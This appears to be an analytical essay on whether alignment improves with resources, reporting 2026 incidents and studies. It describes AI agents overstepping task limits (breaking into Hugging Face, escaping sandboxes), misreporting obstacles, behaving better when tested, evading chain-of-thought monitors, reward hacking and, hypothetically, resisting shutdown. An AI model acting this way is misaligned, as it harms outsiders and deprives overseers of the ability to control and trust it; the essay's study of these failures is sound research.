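AI models can recognise that someone is testing them, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave better during the test than they do elsewhere, much as a driver slows down for speed cameras. If newer models are better at spotting tests, their audit scores could improve while their behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

Leike's team looked for test awareness with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. While developing Opus 4.5, the team found that one set of training data was causing a lot of this awareness, and removed that data. The finished model was both much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, its scores should have got worse. Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress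 in alignment.

That is a good check, but it isn't conclusive. Other parts of the training may also have changed, and could have improved the model's behaviour more than the lost awareness worsened it. The team could reduce only the kinds of awareness it knew how to detect. The check also covers just one model from one company, and Leike acknowledges that he can't speak for models made elsewhere.

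### Work that nobody could grade

In the same account, Leike describes a failure in research on *scalable oversight*, which means methods for judging AI work that people can't fully check unaided. For a good part of 2025, Anthropic aimed this research at hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, such as deciding which of two research plans is more promising. Leike says the company hasn't "really made much progress" on them and doesn't really know why.

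To find out whether a method improves judgement, researchers need tasks for which they already have trusted answers. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with such answers may be ones where careful reasoning is no better than a quick impression, which would leave the method nothing to improve. If so, more funding could solve part of the problem, for example by paying experts to work through harder cases. But a larger budget won't produce a better test if experts can't agree on the answers.

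Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less discouraged. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, and that people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. So Anthropic's disappointing year may reflect the difficulty of the hardest tasks more than a problem with the whole approach.

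Still, differences in resources don't easily explain the contrast with agentic misalignment. One person did most of the work on that problem and the failure almost disappeared, while a much longer effort on fuzzy tasks achieved little. How much added effort improves alignment probably depends on the problem. It seems to help a lot where researchers can score the result and little where they can't, and Leike expects more of the work to be hard to score once models do things that people no longer understand.

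### Whether the present effort is enough

Even if directed effort pays off, the world may not need more of it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December 2025. Transformer quotes him as saying that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, because he thinks current strategies will be enough.

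He had given his reasons in a reply to Evan Hubinger's essay on why alignment remains hard. He thought Anthropic's researchers should carry on, since everyone would be in terrible shape if they all quit, but that other people should do something else. "Current levels of investment seem to be working", he wrote. He argued that developers can recover from many failures, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over, and that they learn what to fix from each one. He also argued that an aligned model can help people check the next one, which will be only slightly smarter.

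Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models, but he expects the problem to get substantially harder for two reasons. First, companies will use their models to design the next ones. A misaligned model could then sabotage the safety research and pass its aims on to its successor, doing lasting harm even if it couldn't take over anything itself. Second, capabilities are growing exponentially, so each model will be further ahead of the one that helps to check it. He added that Anthropic still relies extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

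Another commenter, who had worked on a widely used index of AI capabilities, objected that exponential growth depends on the choice of units. Suppose successive models can complete tasks of one, two, four and eight hours. The gaps between them grow from one hour to two to four, but each gap is the same size if measured in doublings. The index rises in roughly a straight line, which suggests constant gaps. Hubinger granted that the measurement is tricky and pointed to AI revenue, which also grows exponentially.

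The units matter only because they are supposed to predict how hard it is for one model to check the next. Neither man had a measurement of that difficulty. Both think the effort has worked so far, so they disagree mainly about whether the next problems will resemble the old ones. Garriga-Alonso accepts the third premise of the priorities view but rejects its advice because he thinks alignment already gets enough effort.

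### The failures of summer 2026

By the summer, the old level of effort no longer looked sufficient. Agents from at least two companies had acted outside the limits of their tasks and affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had caused trouble in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute. (Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are lines of Claude models, with Mythos usually the most capable.)

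Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had switched on internet access, as was normal for its tests at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

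Anthropic had some warning. In its June report on Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour slightly behind that of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but ahead of nearly all earlier Claude models. It also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of overstepping. The tests had found the tendency, then, but Anthropic seems to have underestimated how much it mattered. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

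OpenAI had a similar experience in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra called the model a significant step forward in alignment and said it was better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

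So a company can improve a behaviour in one model and see it get worse in the next. The shelving also counts in favour of the tests, because they caught the problem before the public had access to the model. The incidents at Hugging Face and the UK institute are more worrying, because the tests themselves gave the agents the opportunity to do damage.

This evidence gives some support to both sides of the earlier exchange. As Garriga-Alonso expected, the failures were survivable and the companies could learn from them. But both companies then decided that they had put in too little effort. Anthropic's success with agentic misalignment also had not carried over to agents that overstep their limits to finish a task, which fits the structural view's claim that good behaviour in one set of situations proves little about others.

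### How the November models behave

Anthropic seems to have learned quickly from the summer. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so a well-behaved model would leave them unfinished. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox.

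| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios in which it went outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

For the Mythos line, that is a drop to less than a twelfth of the earlier level in five months. The drop came before Anthropic announced its large transfer of staff to safety projects, though dozens had already moved. As with agentic misalignment, the company knew which behaviour it wanted to remove and appears to have removed most of it without a huge increase in staff.

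This time, however, evaluation awareness is a bigger problem. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, produced statements that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The company also has an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during audits, and a judge scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the awareness's effect on the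 model's behaviour. The 2025 results were believable because they included such an estimate.

The size of the improvement depends on how often Mythos 5.2 recognised the sandbox scenarios as tests. As a rough calculation, suppose it recognised 43% of them, as in the audits, and never escaped when it did. Its escape rate in the other 57% would then be 5.4%, still a great improvement on 39%. But a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary audit. If the model recognised 95% of the scenarios, its escape rate in the remaining 5% would be 62%, and the improvement might not be real.

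Nothing suggests that the truth is that bad, and Anthropic also draws on outside testing and on monitoring of how its staff use the models. This monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Anthropic found no sign in these cases of a goal beyond finishing the user's task. Ordinary work looks much less like a test, so this is some of the better evidence that the models usually behave. It is weaker evidence about rare and tempting situations, which ordinary work seldom produces.

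OpenAI's latest results show less improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the November system card rates GPT-6.2 about as aligned as GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6.2 was more aware of tests, and its reports on its work more often left out obstacles it had run into.

Monitoring is also getting harder. Companies check for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. OpenAI found in September that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in these notes, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its notes and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Neither company reports catching a model using these abilities to pursue a scheme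 of its own, but the abilities make it less reassuring when monitors find nothing.

They also affect Anthropic's formal argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment test results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic now considers this claim weaker because the new model is more capable. The company still rates the risk as low because, it says, it had more than enough other evidence. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he fears that a company that only updates its old argument with each release will dismiss one small change after another.

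For the priorities view, this means that some alignment work only maintains earlier progress. A team that spent a year building a good test may have to spend the next year rebuilding it for models that can detect that they are being tested.

### Better aligned and more dangerous

Even real improvements may be too small. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University and OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He wrote this in March, before the break-ins. Among the unsolved problems he lists are dishonesty, reward hacking, and resistance to people who try to trick a model into misbehaving. He thinks models are still far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require. (The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions and don't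 plot data.)

GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as its predecessor, so if OpenAI gave its agents twice as many tasks, the number of serious incidents would stay about the same. Each incident could also do more damage, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If each incident did ten times the damage, halving the rate of misbehaviour would not make up for it.

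Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own model Mythos Preview, which misbehaved less often but could do more harm when it did. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, quotes the company's judgement that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" and also the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk".

Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and well-known AI author, said in December 2025, according to Transformer, that companies would have to make their AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. He thinks this is possible but won't happen without regulation. Nobody can measure such a factor precisely, but a twelvefold improvement is a modest start even if the improvement needed is only a small fraction of Russell's figure.

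Barak argues that alignment has kept improving even though people can no longer reliably supervise models by themselves, which he sees as a large piece of good news. He connects this to the lack of much scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. The Hugging Face break-in makes this less reassuring, since one of the agents cited the other agents' attacks as a reason to continue. It shows agents drawing each other into misbehaviour, though not plotting to deceive a monitor. Barak had written that alignment research needed to extend from single conversations to systems with vast numbers of agents.

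He takes a position between the two views on what more resources could do. He thinks researchers need ways to turn computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. Money is therefore useful, but the work is slow because each round has to wait for the one before.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in 2026, is more pessimistic about what resources can achieve. He told The Ezra Klein Show that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, and that the trouble isn't a lack of resources or effort but that "we don't know how". The fall in agentic misalignment is a counterexample if he meant this of every alignment problem, because Anthropic did know how to reduce it. His description fits better for models that behave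 well only while someone is watching. But new science also needs people and equipment, so his view is more a reason to doubt that spending will bring quick results than a reason not to spend.

### Why these are not tests of spending

To measure how alignment responds to resources, researchers would have to change only the resources. In the results above, at least three things changed together.

Effort was one of them, but no company has said how much it spent on aligning each of these models. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an elasticity.

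The models also became more capable, which can improve alignment scores without extra alignment work, because a model that understands its instructions better will break fewer of them by accident. In tests in June, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than the previous Sonnet but less aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Greater ability can't be the whole explanation, though, since Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit despite being stronger on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

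The tests also changed as researchers added scenarios after each new failure and the auditing and judging models improved. The models being tested got better at recognising tests. Better auditors should find more misbehaviour and make progress look smaller than it is, while evaluation awareness hides misbehaviour and makes progress look larger. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Comparing different companies' models on the same test at about the same time avoids part of the problem. The startup Gray Swan did this for reward hacking and found large differences, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI cheated only 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic 4.1%. Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI makes, had a rate of 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, was the worst of the four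 at 62.8%.

A gap that wide is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment simply improves as the industry advances. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to do something that makes a big difference and that the makers of the worst performers do less well or not at all. This fits the priorities view and suggests that some companies could improve a lot by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. But the comparison can't separate the effects of money, skill and choice of training data, and the models differ in size and purpose. It also covers only failures that Gray Swan knew how to score.

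A company could run a much better test by making several copies of one partly trained model and giving the teams that align them different amounts of staff and computing power. Outsiders would then examine every copy with scenarios none of the teams had seen. If the copies whose teams had ten times the resources misbehaved only slightly less, more spending on the same methods would not be worth much. If they misbehaved far less, including in the unfamiliar scenarios, the third premise would have the kind of support it now lacks.

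## Whether safety spending can be separated from capability spending

The priorities view rests on the assumption that spending labelled "safety" improves alignment more than it raises capability. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which raises the standard that alignment has to meet. In a bad case, doubling a government's safety budget could widen the sufficiency gap.

### Methods that do both

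Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings, is the best-known example of safety research that also improves capabilities. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that the technique has made models better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. The same training therefore helps companies sell chatbots and prevent misuse.

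Training can make a model more helpful without making it safe. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used human feedback to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, then to make it harmless. A tester of the version in between posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. That version was very obedient to its user, but it needed the second round of training to be fit for release.

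Debate is another example. Two AI models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may know less than they do, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed this as a safety method and also described how it could improve accuracy at classifying images.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a large model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Without a critic, the model was given maths problems and rewarded whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that convinced the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also took turns as a critic, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with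 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

Debate reduced reward hacking, an alignment failure, and also made the model slightly better at maths. Debate needed careful adjustment, because without a word limit the critic won almost every time by being long-winded. It also doesn't always raise accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been chance.

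### The "Safetywashing" study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to measure whether safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) capture anything that capability benchmarks don't. It coined the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first needed a single number for each model's general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
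2. They rescaled the benchmarks so that each had the same average and the same spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.
4. They ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

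The result is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
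| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
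| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the top four safety benchmarks behaved much like extra capability benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, and many of their scores also rose with the computing power used in training. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

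Two benchmarks with the same purpose can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy, as two measures of calibration show. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which counts only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

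Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. That would fit the café owner's chatbot, which could do the arithmetic but flattered her anyway. They also conclude that alignment benchmarks mostly measure capability, but the benchmarks they used record which answers people or AI judges like, which is closer to measuring usefulness than whether a model behaves well when nobody checks.

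### What a high correlation implies

Suppose five companies each release a model, and researchers test all five for honesty.

| Invented scores | Capability | Honesty | Honesty if every company adopts a fix | Honesty if only B adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 52 | 72 | 52 |
| Model B | 20 | 55 | 75 | 75 |
| Model C | 30 | 61 | 81 | 61 |
| Model D | 40 | 64 | 84 | 64 |
| Model E | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

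At first, the correlation between capability and honesty is 1. A safety team finds a training fix that raises a model's honesty score by 20 points. If every company adopts it, all the models become much more honest and the correlation is still 1. If only company B adopts it, the correlation falls to 0.4.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a newer model's better score is poor evidence that safety research helped, since greater capability would explain it equally well. The correlation doesn't imply that safety research can't improve the score, or that capability alone will raise it to the level people need. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since the correlation would also be close to zero if the scores were random.

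This is a problem for the fund proposed in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities is below a set limit. The aim is sensible, but the fund might turn down the fix in the example, which helped every model equally. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, apply the new method to only one, and compare their safety and capabilities.

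### Later measurements

Newer studies mostly confirm that more capable models don't automatically behave better. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and users' ratings of their general quality.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher academic knowledge scores tended to behave worse (correlation −0.44). The correlation weakened to −0.16 after the researchers added 19 more models, so the first result may have depended on which models they chose. The differences between developers were clearer. Models with similar knowledge scores often behaved quite differently, which agrees with Gray Swan's finding that companies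 differ widely on reward hacking.

Ordinary capability work can undo alignment. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) warns that models may become less safe during later stages of training or during distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. If that happens, more safety work is needed just to restore the lost safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often agreed only weakly. One question in a popular bias test says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may say John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings on this test were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Companies often report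 this as the only bias test for a new commercial model.

These studies support the priorities view in one respect, because they suggest that capability doesn't automatically bring good behaviour, so alignment needs separate funding. But they also show that a funder can't rely on the label "safety", or on a rising safety score, to know what its money paid for.

### The ratio argument

Guest and colleagues argue that safety depends on the ratio of progress in safeguards to progress in potentially dangerous capabilities. Suppose two grants each improve safeguards by 10%. One also raises capabilities by 2%, so the ratio improves by about 8%. The other raises capabilities by 15%, so the ratio falls by about 4%. Someone who looked only at safeguards would think the grants equally good.

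Alignment research can speed up capabilities in several ways. A more obedient model earns more money, which helps pay for training its successor. It is also more useful to the engineers who build that successor. Research on how models work internally has inspired at least one new model design. Some researchers may describe capability work as safety work to get a grant. Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental insights matter much, because so many people already work on capabilities.

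They consider alignment research extremely valuable and don't conclude that governments and charities should stop funding it. They want public money to favour work that does more to reduce large-scale risks than to make products useful. Their examples include detecting deception and building *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous tendency to study it.

Like any comparison of rates, the argument is hard to apply precisely. Even an improving ratio may not be enough, as in the example of the invented bank assistant. The ratio is most useful for choosing between two projects, because a funder then needs only a rough idea of which one adds less to capabilities.

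### Which failures customers notice

The overlap between safety and capability spending may help alignment. If obedient models sell better, companies will pay for alignment without any change in society's priorities. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this, since a model that oversteps its limits is hard to sell. Poor alignment may also slow capabilities down. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that people can't make much use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research.

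The reply holds for failures that customers notice and dislike. If a coding assistant ignores its instructions, the programmer may complain the same afternoon. But the café owner may prefer the chatbot that flatters her until her business closes, and then she may blame the rent rather than the chatbot. Customer satisfaction also would not have protected Hugging Face, which was the victim of OpenAI's agents and hadn't asked them to do anything.

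Customers also miss rare failures. Suppose an assistant does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, and each customer gives it 1,000 tasks a year. The average customer would see one such failure every hundred years, but among a million customers there would be 10,000 a year. Customers mostly pay for better average performance, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* distinguishes from limiting the worst outcomes.

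Companies' published research partly supports the reply. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, which has an obvious commercial use. Only one was about model organisms, and none was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, risks that mattered two years later in the Hugging Face break-in.

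However, 24% of the papers were about understanding what happens inside models, where the commercial benefit is indirect. Much of that work came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain it better than profit does. Companies also leave some research unpublished, and they have done more on neglected topics since 2024. Still, the count is a reason to doubt that commercial demand would direct safety research to where the danger is.

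Partly successful alignment research could even make things worse, a problem Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and give customers another $100 million in benefits, but cause $2 billion of expected damage, a tenth of which the developer would have to pay for. The developer would lose money, so it keeps the model private. Then alignment research cuts the expected damage to $500 million. The developer's share is now only $50 million, so it releases the model, and society bears $500 million of expected damage for $200 million of benefits. More alignment research could solve this problem, but so could a law that makes developers pay for more of the damage.

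### The alignment tax

Whether companies use a safety method also depends on what it costs them. The *alignment tax* is the performance or speed that a system loses when its developer makes it safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it for test scores:

*alignment tax = general performance before safety training − general performance after it*

If a model scores 80 before safety training and 77 afterwards, the alignment tax is 3 points. The tax can also include extra computing power, such as that needed for OpenAI's monitoring.

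The tax varies a lot, even for one method. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an alignment method with adjustable strength. At a strong setting, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model fell from 82.2% to 65.5% on school-level maths problems, while a version of Meta's Llama fell only from 57.0% to 54.7%. Both models scored higher on a standard test of truthfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rejects this because the loss depends on how researchers train and test the model. The debate experiment supports that view, since its tax on maths accuracy was negative, although training was slower.

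If a method's alignment tax is negative, companies would adopt it for profit, which makes the commercial reply strong. But the method also raises capabilities, which makes the ratio argument more pressing. If the tax is small, a careful company can still adopt the method, so research that finds such a method is likely to make a practical difference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes this case for its own technique, which adds synthetic data to a model's early training and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

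If a safety method carries a large alignment tax, competition would discourage companies from using it, so the priorities view would need rules or agreements that require every company to use it. Research can also lower the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a training method meant to make models safer without weakening their reasoning. Money spent on lowering the tax might therefore do more good than money spent on slightly safer methods whose tax is too high for anyone to use them.

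The strongest support for the structural view would be a tax that grows as models become more capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring the tax at a fixed level of safety, because otherwise a method that achieves little can appear to have a low tax. In its simplified model, the share of a system's capability budget left for useful work is 1 minus the ratio of the burden of safety corrections to the whole budget. If the budget is 100 and the burden is 10, 90% is left. If the budget grows to 1,000 and the burden to 100, the share is still 90%, but if the burden grows to 500, the share falls to 50%. If the burden keeps growing faster than the budget, each new generation will have a smaller share left for useful work. This model could understate the problem, because a more capable system usually has to meet a higher standard of safety.

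## Why competence may be easier to train than good aims

The alignment tax would keep growing if ordinary training improved models' competence faster than their aims. Defenders of the structural view expect this for three main reasons. First, a system gets corrective feedback from the world when it makes mistakes, but not when its aims are bad. Second, showing that a system can do something takes much less evidence than showing that it will never do something else. Third, people can train a system to behave well only as long as they can tell whether it is behaving well.

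### Reality corrects mistakes but not aims

Suppose a company trains an AI to order stock for a chain of shops and rewards it according to the profit in the accounts. If the AI wrongly expects ice cream to sell best in January, it orders too much, the profit falls, and training corrects the belief. But the AI might be aiming either to make the shops profitable or to make the accounts show a profit. It can't edit the accounts during training, so both aims lead to the same orders and earn the same reward. The aims lead to different behavior only when somebody lets the AI do the bookkeeping, and an AI with the second aim can then use what it knows about business to fake the figures.

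Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the general argument in 2022, Yudkowsky in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. It runs roughly like this:

1. False beliefs and bad plans lead to worse results, so training corrects them.
2. Accurate reasoning and good planning help with very different tasks, so training on many tasks pushes a system towards one general competence.
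3. Many different aims produce the same behaviour in training, and nothing of similar strength pushes a system towards the intended one.
4. A capable enough system will face situations very unlike its training.
5. Therefore its competence will carry over to those situations, but its good behaviour may not.

Soares pictures competence as a well that systems slide into from many starting points, and he says alignment has no such well. He calls the moment when a system starts to work well far outside its training the "sharp left turn", and describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that reaches it. OpenMind has trained its AI in video games to pursue a stated objective, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

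After the turn, the AI still avoids convincing itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, as OpenMind trained it to, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any aim. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve much. On this view, greater competence works against some kinds of good behaviour.

Both men support the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it left our ancestors with hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough while food was scarce. Humans later became clever enough to understand how genes spread, but they didn't adopt that as their goal, and they invented condoms. Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour diverged from spreading genes late and suddenly. He counts humanity's rise as taking 50,000 years, and even farming, which came some 40,000 years in, didn't cause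 the divergence, so an observer would have seen tens of thousands of years of apparent success.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why selection produces such indirect drives. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to hide them. To hide them as part of a plan to survive and breed, it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to get through the winter long before they could have evolved such a brain. The supplement argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, also settles on whatever improves the score soonest. Ratings rarely distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they were helped, so a chatbot can end up with something like an urge to flatter, which would explain the one that congratulated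 the café owner.

### Developers are not natural selection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the sudden leap in human abilities and people's use of condoms, even though evolution selected for reproduction, both had causes that AI training doesn't share.

He explains the leap with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. In other animals, death wipes out what all those adjustments achieved. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 through culture, knowledge would have built up about 100,000 times faster than evolution could manage. AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to release, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. (Pope's history may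 be too tidy. Other animals also pass things on, by teaching their young or, like beavers, by leaving them a dam.)

He argues that condom use is a poor example of a trained system going wrong in a new situation, because people today learn from birth in a modern environment and from modern rewards. Comparing them with Stone Age people therefore involves two systems with different training, rather than one system trained in the Stone Age and then released into the present.

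Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for example if AI systems took over much of the research. But he expects that people will be able to experiment along the way and that alignment methods will carry over from one type of model to the next. He expects human feedback methods to need some adjustment, which he regards as ordinary engineering.

Unlike natural selection, developers choose what to reward and can change it when they dislike the result. I think this difference matters more than anything about the Stone Age. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as the better comparison for this reason. People wanted friendly dogs and got them by repeatedly breeding the friendliest ones. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues instead that people who train AI play the part of natural selection, because they don't know what structures inside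 the model produce the behaviour they reward. Breeding seems to me to fall between the two.

Breeders don't know what goes on inside the dog either, but they know which traits they want, and they get them as long as they can see them. A breeder who judged dogs only in the show ring might get dogs that are calm only there.

Language models are also first trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about honesty, promises and kindness. Developers therefore only have to get the model to act on an idea of honesty it has already learned, rather than create that idea from nothing. Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his safety job, thinks this is why training a model on a short list of written principles works so well.

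The dispute is over whether a model acts on what it knows. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a restatement of the institute's case, says that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having human values. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. The results in *Safetywashing* support this view, since more capable models knew more about everyday ethics but tended to behave more ruthlessly in text adventure games.

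### What remains without evolution

MIRI's restatement keeps the evolutionary analogy. It concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says the relevant similarity is that both find simple solutions first and build on them. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict, because dismissing every past case that can be explained by causes absent in AI would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, but a single case that differs from AI training in several known ways is still weak evidence.

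The argument doesn't depend on comparing AI to human evolution, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, grants is not a great analogy. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues instead that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values.

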